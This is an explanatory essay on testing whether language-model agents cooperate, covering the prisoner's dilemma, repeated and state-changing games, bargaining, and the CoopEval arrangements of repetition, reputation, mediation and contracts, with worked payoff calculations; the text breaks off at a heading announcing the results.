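# Do language model agents cooperate? Evidence from social dilemmas, buyer-seller negotiation and environments with a changing state

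## Social dilemmas, bargaining and state: the basic ideas

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue, which enables it to answer questions, follow instructions and hold a conversation. An LLM agent is an LLM that receives a description of a situation and chooses actions or sends messages in it. Developers now build these agents for commerce, financial trading and business decisions, where they meet agents that work for someone else and share only some of their interests. Most researchers who study whether agents cooperate in such situations borrow their tests from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes also depend on what others choose.

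The most common tests of cooperation are social dilemmas and bargaining problems. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so than if everyone cooperates. In a bargaining problem, both parties can gain from a deal but want different terms, as when a buyer and a seller want different prices.

### How a language model plays a game

The model receives the game as text, and that text is also its only record of past play. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They turn a table of payoffs into a few sentences of rules, with neutral labels ("F" and "J") for the two options so that loaded wording does not influence the choice. They send the rules and a question to two models separately and read a one-word answer from each. Then they append both choices and both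 scores to the text and send it all again for the next round, without changing the models themselves.

Later designs require more than a one-word answer. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among LLM agents, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label the actions A0 and A1, list the points for every combination and tell the agent to maximise its own total. Most of their agents reason in writing before answering. Each reply must end with a line in a fixed format that gives every action a percentage, and a program then picks the action at random using those percentages. The program makes the pick because earlier work had found that models were poor at randomising their own moves.

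A payoff table describes a dilemma only if its numbers cover everything the player cares about, and nobody can say what an LLM agent cares about without a stated goal. The instruction about points supplies that goal, but it also means that an agent acting selfishly is doing as it was told. The experiment therefore measures how an agent pursues a selfish goal, and it gives much weaker evidence about what the same model would do if its user had said nothing about points.

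### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard social dilemma for two players is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story: a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners, in separate cells, a better deal for confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. Silence is the cooperative move here and confession the selfish one, or defection. With points in place of prison terms, the game that Tewolde and colleagues use looks like this (Player 1's points come first in each cell):

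| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns one point more either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Player 2. The exact payoffs matter less than their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines the game as one where a lone defector gets the most, followed by a mutual cooperator, a mutual defector and then a lone cooperator.

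A player's best response is the choice that earns the most given what the others do. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody can gain by changing alone. In the table, only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can go from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, where each earns 2, to mutual defection, where each earns 1.

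There is a compact way to see where the conflict comes from. Let Player 1 cooperate with probability p and Player 2 with probability q. Player 1's expected score works out at

2q + 1 − p.

Player 1 controls only p, and raising it can only lower the score. The larger term, 2q, depends on the other player. Cooperating therefore lowers the cooperator's score by one point and raises the other player's by two. Tewolde and colleagues print a reply from Google's Gemini 3 Flash that contains this same derivation. The reply then includes the remark that mutual cooperation would give both players more points, but its final line assigns 0% to cooperating.

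### Repetition, retaliation and the last round

The argument for defection assumes that the players will not meet again, or at least that today's move does not affect later ones. In a repeated game, the players face the same payoffs for several rounds and can see earlier moves. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. A player can now make cooperation conditional on what the others have done. One such strategy, called the grim trigger, is to cooperate until another player defects and then defect forever.

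Whether it sustains cooperation among self-interested players depends on δ. Against a grim-trigger opponent, cooperating throughout earns 2 points a round. Weighting each future round by the chance that it takes place gives

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

Defecting now earns 3 once and, since the opponent will never cooperate again, 1 in every round after that:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

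Cooperating is at least as good when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) leaves 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from that defection and the punishment payoff. A defector gains one point today and loses one in each later round, so defection brings no net gain once at least one further round is expected. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which means four further rounds on average, well above the one needed. The threat of punishment is also credible, because defecting is the best response to an opponent that will defect for ever.

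Always defecting is also an equilibrium for both players, whatever δ is, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Repetition adds a cooperative equilibrium, but the players may still reach the one in which both defect.

Grim trigger is also harsh, since one defection, even by mistake, ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs above, it also needs a δ of at least 0.5 to make cooperation worthwhile, because a single defection gains one point now and loses two in the next round if the defector then returns to cooperating. Tit-for-tat became famous after the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists in the early 1980s to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It won, and then won a second tournament whose sixty-three entrants had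 all received the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and it is easy for other players to understand.

Tit-for-tat's reputation has since declined somewhat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it came fourteenth of fifty in the later tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's, and how well any strategy does depends on which others are present. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and the two then take turns defecting. Researchers who test LLM agents still use it as a benchmark, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as the only correct strategy.

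Self-interested players who know each other to be self-interested have no reason to cooperate if they know which round is last. Suppose both know that the game has ten rounds. In round ten they have no future rounds to protect, so they defect, as they would in a one-shot game. In round nine they expect that defection whatever they do, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, requires only a known upper limit on the number of rounds. People seldom play this way. In long games of fixed length they behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the final few rounds. Many theorists take this as a sign that the argument assumes too much about what players know of one another's rationality.

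Whether players know when a game will end affects how to read the results of an experiment. The games of Akata and colleagues last a known ten rounds, and they note that a rational player would defect throughout, so an agent that defects may still understand the value of cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues instead tell their agents that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. They actually run fifteen rounds every time and weight each round's points by the probability that play would have reached it, which avoids the noise from games that happen to stop early. They warn against taking an unweighted average, because that score would belong to a different game from the one described in the prompt.

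### Dilemmas for larger groups

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a common fund, which is multiplied by some factor and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Tewolde and colleagues use three players with one point each and a factor of 1.5. A contributed point becomes 1.5 points, but the contributor gets back only 0.5. Each player ends with 1.5 points if all three contribute and 1 point if nobody does. If only two contribute, they end with 1 point each and the free-rider ends with 2. Not contributing is the dominant strategy, as defecting is in the two-player game, and the same holds whenever the factor is greater than one but smaller than the number of players.

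In a common-pool dilemma, the group already has a resource, such as a pasture or a fishing ground. Each member gains by taking more of it, but taking too much ruins it for everyone. Many such resources collapse only when use passes a threshold. Taking more is then not quite a dominant strategy, because a farmer whose restraint would save the pasture does better to hold back, though he will rarely know that he is in that position.

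### Bargaining over a price

Suppose a buyer would pay at most 100 for an object and a seller would accept no less than 60, which is what it cost her. These limits are their reservation prices, and the difference between them, 40, is the surplus. At a price of 80, each gains 20. At 95, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 35. Any price between the limits divides the same surplus of 40, but if they reach no deal (an impasse), the total gain is zero.

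*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how to do it. This sounds similar enough to a prisoner's dilemma that the two are easy to confuse.

However, no bargaining strategy is best against everything the other side might do. Holding out for 85 works against a buyer who will give in, but loses the deal with one who will not go above 75. If the seller will not go below 85, the buyer's best response is to pay 85 and keep his surplus of 15, because refusing leaves him with nothing. If the buyer will not go above 65, the seller's best response is to take 65. Any price from 60 to 100 can be an equilibrium in this way, and no other price would be better for both sides. Whereas self-interest in the prisoner's dilemma leads to a single outcome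 that both players regret, in bargaining it leaves a range of acceptable outcomes. The two sides disagree about which to choose, and much of bargaining theory consists of theorems meant to settle that disagreement.

A concession also differs from a cooperative move. In the table above, a player who cooperates loses one point and the other player gains two, so their total rises by one. When a seller lowers her price by five, she loses five and the buyer gains five, so their total does not change. An agent that concedes easily is therefore not necessarily cooperative, and an agent that bargains hard does not reduce the total if it still closes the deal.

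Bargaining calls for cooperation because both sides have to find a price they can accept, usually without knowing the other's limit. Each is tempted to misstate its own. If the seller insists that she cannot go below 85 and the buyer that he cannot go above 75, and neither gives way, they lose the 40 points they could have shared. This resembles a social dilemma, since exaggeration that helps each side alone can leave both worse off. A similar problem can arise after they agree on a price if nobody enforces the deal, because the buyer would rather have the goods without paying, and the seller the money without delivering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such an exchange, in which two people would each like the other's cap, and it has exactly the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. An experiment in which software carries out the agreed trade does not test this part of the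 problem.

An experiment on bargaining therefore needs at least two measures. The first is the share of possible deals that the agents close, or of the possible surplus that they realise, which is evidence about cooperation. The second is the average price, which mostly shows who bargained better.

### Turns, rounds and state

An experiment can be long in three quite different ways, and descriptions of "multi-turn" or "long-horizon" tests often run them together.

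A game in which agents make a single choice from the table above is one-shot, even if they exchange fifty messages first. Non-binding talk does not change the payoffs, so defecting remains dominant however many promises the agents make. This is why Tewolde and colleagues do not count such talk among the arrangements that can resolve a social dilemma. Talk may change what people or models do, but in theory it gives a purely self-interested player no reason to keep its word. Similarly, a negotiation with twenty offers that ends in one sale is a single deal, unless delay itself leaves the parties worse off.

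Agents may instead play many rounds of the same game. The record of past moves grows and players can base their moves on it, but the game stays the same. After a defection in round one, round two offers the same two actions and the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting does lasting harm only through the other player's reaction, so it does none if that player always forgives.

In other settings, actions change the state, meaning the facts about the environment that determine later options and payoffs. If two farmers overgraze a pasture this year, less grass grows next year, even if neither farmer reacts to what the other did. What counts as cooperative can also change, since a herd that does no damage to a full pasture may destroy a thin one. An agent therefore has to predict how its action will affect the resource as well as how the other agent will interpret that action. A small example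 is the centipede game, here with a stack of four one-dollar bills. Two players take turns removing one or two bills, and the game ends when someone takes two or the stack runs out. Each move changes how much is left to play for and determines whether there is another move. If both players always take one bill, each ends up with two dollars. If the first player takes two on her first turn, she gets two dollars, the other player gets nothing, and two dollars stay on the table.

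The record of past moves is technically a state too, since good play can depend on it. The narrower usage separates a list of earlier choices from a report on how much grass is left, which are easy to confuse in a prompt because the model receives both as text. Games in which the players' actions change the state are called Markov games, and a social dilemma inside one is a sequential social dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues test four dilemmas under several sets of rules and leave sequential ones to future work.

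## The argument that one-shot games leave out what cooperation requires

Critics of one-shot tests argue that people will want agents to cooperate in settings where each action changes a state, such as the stock of fish in a fishery, the condition of irrigation channels, or the unpaid invoices and trust between a supplier and a customer. Whether an act is cooperative in these settings depends on the state and on what follows from the act. A one-shot game has no stock and no later rounds, and one of its actions counts as cooperative before anyone has played. The critics conclude that an agent's choice in such a game does not establish what it would do in a fishery. A model that defects in the game may well overfish too, but showing that requires testing it in a fishery.

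Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, made this argument for reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In a payoff table, cooperating is a single indivisible act. Outside the laboratory it takes time, so "cooperative" describes a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Leibo and colleagues add that people can cooperate to a greater or lesser degree, that each party sees some of what the other is starting to do, and that nobody sees the whole situation. Theorists of the evolution of cooperation have a similar complaint about their own field. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020), for example, notes that most standard models treat the environment as static and independent of what the players do. On a common pasture,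 by contrast, herders may be forced to cooperate while the grass is depleted and then be tempted to defect once it is plentiful again.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that existing studies of social dilemmas and buyer-seller negotiation do not require LLM agents to reason about a complex state over many turns. Their test, CT-Bench, puts two agents on a four-by-four board of coloured squares, where entering a square requires a chip of the same colour. On some boards neither player has the right chips to reach the goal alone, so each promises to supply chips for some of the other's moves. The promises are not binding, and one player usually has to supply chips first. If each needs two chips from the other, the scoring rules give both players 70 points when they take the shortest path and keep their promises. If one player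 accepts the partner's chips and then refuses to supply any in return, that player finishes with 80 points and the partner, who cannot reach the goal, gets nothing.

The paper's criticism of earlier work is somewhat too broad, because the studies it lists include GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents share a resource and often deplete it. The paper also describes its own experiments as one-shot. A single board takes many turns, so "one-shot" here means that a pair of agents plays a board once and does not meet again. Every game pairs a model with a copy of itself.

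### Markov games and sequential social dilemmas

The usual formal setting for the argument is the Markov game, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, credit to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. A Markov game consists of:

- a set of n players and a set S of states;
- a set of actions Aⁱ for each player i;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the players jointly choose the actions a in state s;
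- a reward function rⁱ(s, a) for each player, which depends on the state as well as the actions;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's.

Each player follows a policy and tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the player's reward at step t. A constant chance δ of another round discounts later rewards in the same way as γ. If players see only part of the state, as in most of the grid games that researchers use, the definition must also include a function that specifies what each player observes. A payoff table is the special case with one state, so its transition function is trivial.

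To say when a Markov game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues choose one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting. They let pairs of these policies play from some starting state and record the long-term payoffs. Call the payoff R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

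R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S,

and at least one of two further conditions holds:

greed: T > R, or fear: P > S.

The condition 2R > T + S means that the players do better if they both cooperate than if they take turns exploiting each other. Greed is a reason to defect against a player who cooperates, and fear is a reason to defect against one who might defect. The prisoner's dilemma involves both. The stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, involves only fear, and chicken involves only greed.

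With more than two players the payoff table becomes unwieldy, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a Schelling diagram in its place. The diagram has two curves. For every number of other players who cooperate, one curve gives what a further player would earn by cooperating and the other what that player would earn by defecting. The three-player public goods game described earlier, with one point each and a factor of 1.5, gives these values:

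| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from contributing** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Payoff from keeping the point** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

On a graph of payoffs against the number of other contributors, keeping and contributing form two parallel lines, with keeping always half a point higher. Fear is the gap at the left end, where a contributor would be alone, and greed is the gap at the right end, where a free-rider profits from everyone else's contributions. The game is a dilemma because the right end of the contributing line is above the left end of the keeping line, so everyone does better when all contribute than when all keep. In a stag hunt with many players, the lines would cross, with defecting ahead on the left and cooperating ahead on the right.

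### A resource that collapses

A small change to the standard prisoner's dilemma shows how much a state can matter. The payoffs are still 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the two players share a pasture. Any defection destroys it, and both players then get 0 in every later round. After each round, another follows with probability δ = 0.8. A player can cooperate for as long as the pasture lasts or defect at once.

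If both cooperate, each earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. A lone defector earns 3 and then nothing. The lone cooperator earns 0, and if both defect each earns 1. In long-term payoffs, the game looks like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting no longer dominates. It is still the better reply to a defector (a payoff of 1 rather than 0), but cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator (10 rather than 3). Players still have a reason to defect out of fear but no longer out of greed, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Cooperation is a best response to cooperation whenever 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3.

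In the ordinary repeated game, the grim trigger sustained cooperation only if δ was at least 1/2. The threshold is lower on the pasture because the rounds after a defection yield 0 instead of 1. Cooperation there also does not require anyone to retaliate. If the partner always cooperates, an agent that defects in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma earns 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15, compared with 10 for cooperating. On the pasture it earns only 3, because the pasture collapses after the first defection.

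Over a single round, defecting still yields more than cooperating, 3 against 2, but it falls behind from the second round on. Hughes and colleagues call a sequential dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best policy over a short enough horizon.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so each player still has to judge whether the other will cooperate. If the partner will cooperate throughout with probability p and otherwise defect at once, cooperating earns 10p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Cooperating is better once p exceeds 1/8, so a little trust is enough. But cooperation would break down if the players knew in advance when defection would come. An agent certain that its partner will defect in round ten does best to defect in round nine, which earns 3, whereas waiting until round ten to defect earns an average of 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

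Suppose three agents play both the one-shot game and the pasture game. The first wants as many points as possible and reasons correctly, so it defects in the one-shot game but cooperates on the pasture when it has some reason to trust its partner. The second has the same goal but looks only one round ahead, so it defects in both. The third cooperates everywhere out of habit. The first two agents make the same choice in the one-shot game, so that game can't be used to distinguish them, although the first preserves the pasture and the second destroys it.

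Total collapse is an extreme case, but milder damage can have a similar effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit, b_A when the environment is productive and the smaller b_B when it is degraded. Any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Suppose both players cooperate in both states. A player who defects once saves c, but in the next round the partner's cooperation is worth b_B instead of b_A. Cooperation is therefore stable when

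γ > c / (b_A − b_B).

With a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1, γ has to exceed 1/2. In their simulations, simple reinforcement learners that started out defecting learned to cooperate in both states, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019) study populations in which successful strategies spread. They find that when mutual cooperation leads to a more profitable game and any other outcome leads to a less profitable one, even a slight difference between the two games considerably lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs. In games like these, a one-shot test would understate how often a self-interested agent has reason to cooperate.

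### Two games with the same payoff table

Replacing the state with a table of the long-term payoffs (10, 3, 1 and 0) would let an agent choose between the two policies in one move. It would also remove a large part of the agent's task, because whoever fills in the table must first work out what will happen to the pasture. Leibo and colleagues add experimental evidence against relying on such tables, from two games that can reduce to the same kind of table and still produce different behaviour.

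In Gathering, two players move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The agents were small neural networks that learned from scratch over 40 million steps. The agents became aggressive where apples were scarce or a hit player stayed away for a long time, but mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there.

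The researchers then labelled policies as cooperating if they came from conditions that had produced peaceful or joint behaviour, and as defecting if they came from the opposite conditions. They matched sampled pairs of policies against each other and averaged the scores into payoff tables. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, as well as games of chicken and stag hunts under other settings. Anyone who modelled the two games by their prisoner's dilemma tables would have expected agents to behave in much the same way in both.

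Yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger networks, defection increased in Gathering and decreased in Wolfpack. They explain that larger networks made the agents better at whichever behavior was harder. Defecting is harder in Gathering because it requires hitting a moving rival, while picking apples takes almost no attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, agents can easily hunt alone but need coordination to hunt together. No adjustment of the payoffs in a table would capture this effect of the agents' capability.

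Agents that gave more weight to the future also defected more readily in both games, which one would not expect from the pasture example. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. Geng and colleagues find that caring about the future promotes cooperation, but in their games the later benefits come from cooperating. The effect of patience therefore depends on which action brings the delayed benefit, and a one-shot payoff table doesn't record when benefits arrive.

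These experiments apply only partly to LLM agents. The small networks had to discover by trial and error that the beam existed and how to aim it, whereas an LLM can read the rules and already has some idea of what fighting over apples involves. It is more likely to struggle with planning a course of action and carrying it out over hundreds of steps. In any test setting, it is still reasonable to ask whether cooperation or defection is harder to carry out.

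### What the setting demands of an agent

An agent on a real pasture would have to keep track of the grass, often from a description of only part of it. It would have to predict what its own herd and its neighbour's will do to the grass, and whether the damage can be undone. It would then have to give enough weight to next year's grass when deciding how much milk to produce this year.

The agent would also have to work out who had contributed what. If the grass thins after a dry summer in which the neighbour added a cow, the agent has to decide how much of the loss to blame on the neighbour. Restraint is even harder to credit, because the only evidence of it is grass that is still there. This problem barely arises in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the record lists each player's move.

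According to Hughes and colleagues, learning agents face two main obstacles, coordinating as a group and connecting a present defection to a later loss. They call the second temporal credit assignment. To address it, they made the agents averse to unequal rewards, so that a defector who got ahead of the others received a penalty immediately, long before the resource ran down. An LLM agent whose weights stay fixed during play has to connect defection to later loss by reasoning about the text it is given.

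When the state of a resource changes, cooperation also needs to be measured separately in each state. The same overall rate could come from agents that hold back when the resource is nearly gone or from agents that hold back only when it is plentiful, with very different consequences. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) reports separate rates. Its agents, which came from an evolutionary search and were not LLMs, cooperated about 95% of the time when the resource was rich, 98% when it was poor and 92% when it had collapsed.

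### Objections and replies

A repeated game with a long record of past moves shows whether an agent understands other players' reactions, but gives no evidence about whether it understands how actions change the environment, such as how grazing depletes a pasture. Some would object that the record is itself a state, so repeated games already test what the critics ask for. Geng and colleagues prove an exact correspondence between the grim trigger and a policy of cooperating in a productive environment and defecting in a degraded one. But a record affects the game only through the players' reactions to it, and Geng and colleagues also find that unconditional cooperation can be stable when the environment changes but is never stable in the plain repeated game, where the best reply to it is to defect.

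The record of past moves is also a difficult kind of state for a language model to use. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, find that the way experimenters write this record into the prompt changes how agents play. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports in its subtitle that longer recall erodes cooperative intent. Still, the objection narrows the argument. Repeated games do test whether agents weigh delayed effects, so the critics' case against them is much weaker than their case against one-shot games.

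A more practical worry is that complex settings make it hard to tell inability from unwillingness. An agent that ruins a fishery may be selfish, or it may have misread the stock. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), language models did poorly both at negotiation and at cooperative tasks such as Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Since nobody can gain by defecting in Hanabi, a poor result has to come from a lack of skill, and the same lack of skill could look like selfishness in a game with mixed motives. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) limited their negotiation game to one type of item, partly because earlier work had found that models of up to 70 billion parameters struggled to follow instructions involving several items over several rounds.

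Experimenters can answer this objection with controls. CT-Bench includes boards on which each player can reach the goal alone, so a model that fails there has a problem with the rules or with planning. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a game's hidden rules each agent has discovered and compares this with what the agent then does. In its experiments with recent models, learning the rules often raised scores but did not reliably sustain cooperation. Ignorance of the rules therefore cannot fully explain the failures to cooperate, though agents may also know the rules and still plan badly. Without such controls, the objection holds, and a collapsed resource is poor evidence of a selfish motive.

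Simple games also have exact benchmarks, because the payoff table determines what equilibrium play and full cooperation would earn. Tewolde and colleagues use those two payoffs as reference points when they compare pairs of models. Goodyear and colleagues chose a traffic-routing game for a similar reason. They note that strategic skill is hard to assess in elaborate games such as Werewolf because these games lack well-defined equilibria. Hughes and colleagues concede that nobody can work out the cooperating and defecting policies analytically in complex Markov games.

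However, this loss comes from a game's size rather than from a changing state in itself. The pasture game has two states and takes a few lines to solve, and some shared-pool experiments allow exact best-response tests. For larger games, Hughes and colleagues estimate the Schelling diagram by altering the environment, for instance by preventing some agents from picking apples where few are left, and then measuring what everyone earns. Such a diagram can establish that the game is a dilemma, but it describes only the policies the researchers trained. The researchers also partly choose where to draw the line between cooperating and defecting, because most behaviour in these games is a matter of degree.

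Simple games make it easier to compare how models respond to a particular incentive, because a researcher can change one payoff, keep everything else fixed and repeat the game a thousand times. This is hardly possible in a simulated environment where rivers and orchards change over time. It is less clear that simple games isolate a model's motives. The model may just be following the instruction to maximise its points, or it may recognise a famous game from its training data. Because of this second possibility, Piche and colleagues removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma and relabelled its actions.

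Even knowing that an agent wants only more points would not be enough to predict its behaviour, because that motive leads to defection in the payoff table and can lead to cooperation on the pasture. Leibo and colleagues accept that a more realistic model would not be especially useful if it led to the same conclusions as a simple one. By that standard, a large simulated world is often unnecessary, because adding one destructible resource to the standard payoff table is enough to change which action a self-interested agent should choose.

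## Games played once, and the arrangements that restore cooperation

One-shot games let researchers change the rules around a dilemma and watch how the same agents respond, though they lack a shared resource, such as a fishery or pasture, that agents can deplete. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to do this. They first have LLM agents play four social dilemmas once, then add, one at a time, arrangements that in theory make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

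The researchers test six agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its much older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that must answer immediately. Every model plays every other model and copies of itself, and they run each combination three times. This produces more than 50,000 decisions in total, but few for any one pairing, so the researchers draw their conclusions from the averages. In the prompt, they tell each agent to maximise its own points.

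### Four dilemmas with no arrangement

Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both earn 5 if both name 5, but a seller who expects a 5 can earn 6 by naming 4. A seller who expects a 4 can earn 5 by naming 3, and the undercutting continues until both name 2 and earn 2.

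In the trust game, an investor has already handed one dollar to a trustee and decides whether to add four more. The trustee's business multiplies the money by four. Without seeing the investor's decision, the trustee chooses whether to split the proceeds or keep them. If the investor adds the money and the trustee splits the proceeds, each gets 10 dollars. The trustee always gets more by keeping the proceeds, so an investor who expects this does not add the money, and each ends up with 4 dollars.

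To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma the agents averaged 1.097 points, which becomes (1.097 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.097. Each cooperative move in that game adds one point to the pair's total, so the rescaled average equals the share of cooperative moves, just under 10%. The same holds in the public goods game. In the trust game the score equals the share of investors who invest, because sharing only moves money from one player to the other. A single model can score above 1 by profiting from the others, or below 0 if they profit from it.

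With no arrangement in place, the average score over the four games was 0.072. The five newer models almost always defected, and in most cases did so every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point in roughly 80% of cases. If one model in six cooperated half the time and the other five never did, the score in the prisoner's dilemma would be about 0.083, so GPT-4o accounts for most of the cooperation there. Cooperating lowered GPT-4o's own average to −0.132, less than it would have earned if every player had defected.

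### How the arrangements work

Under repetition, the agents keep the same partners and see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they are paired at random each round, so an agent that suffers a defection may never be able to retaliate. The defector's future partners can retaliate instead, because they see its record.

Tewolde and colleagues test a short record, which contains the partner's own recent rounds, and a long record, which adds the earlier history of the agents that the partner met and of the agents they had met. In theory, the long record is better because agents can use it to tell punishment from exploitation. If an agent refuses to cooperate with a known defector, a later partner who sees only that refusal may mistake the agent for a defector and punish it in turn.

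A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Its move depends on how many agents delegate, and everyone knows the rule in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. An agent whose partner delegates then earns 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting alone and 0 by cooperating alone. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects, which is the best response to either move. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and it is better when the other player also delegates.

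A contract attaches payments between the players to their actions and takes effect only if all of them sign. Suppose it makes any defector pay the other player 2 points. The prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns one point more whatever the other player does. The contract creates no new points, and if both cooperate nobody pays anything.

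The agents design these mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes a design, all of them vote for as many proposals as they approve of, and the game is played under the winning design. Unlike the promises in CT-Bench, this design is enforced by the software. In a real fishery, someone would have to observe the catches and collect the payments.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation among selfish players. If some combination of actions in a game would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium does, the players can earn those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts. In such an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy at any point, including points that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats. Players can also earn these payoffs in a subgame perfect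 equilibrium under repetition, or under reputation with the long record, if the continuation probability δ is high enough.

The proof uses relatives of the grim trigger, with the bad equilibrium as the punishment. The δ that repetition needs follows from the same calculation as before. If g is the most that a player can gain by defecting once, and d the loss in each later round, defecting does not pay when

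δ ≥ g / (g + d).

The minimum δ that can sustain cooperation is 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, a player who undercuts a price of 5 gains 1 and then loses 3 a round, so the minimum is 0.25. The trust game requires the highest δ, at least 0.625, because a trustee who keeps everything gains 10 and then loses 6 a round. The experiments use a δ of 0.8, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in all four games.

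However, the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement, and the proof does not show that agents will propose a good mediator, vote for it or expect others to delegate. These models can have trouble choosing the better of two equilibria. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on the cooperative one.

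The proof for repetition and reputation also assumes an unlimited record. For records that stop after a fixed number of rounds, as in the experiments, and for the short form of reputation, the researchers prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if the record is long enough and δ is high enough. That equilibrium may depend on threats that no player would want to carry out.

### What the agents did

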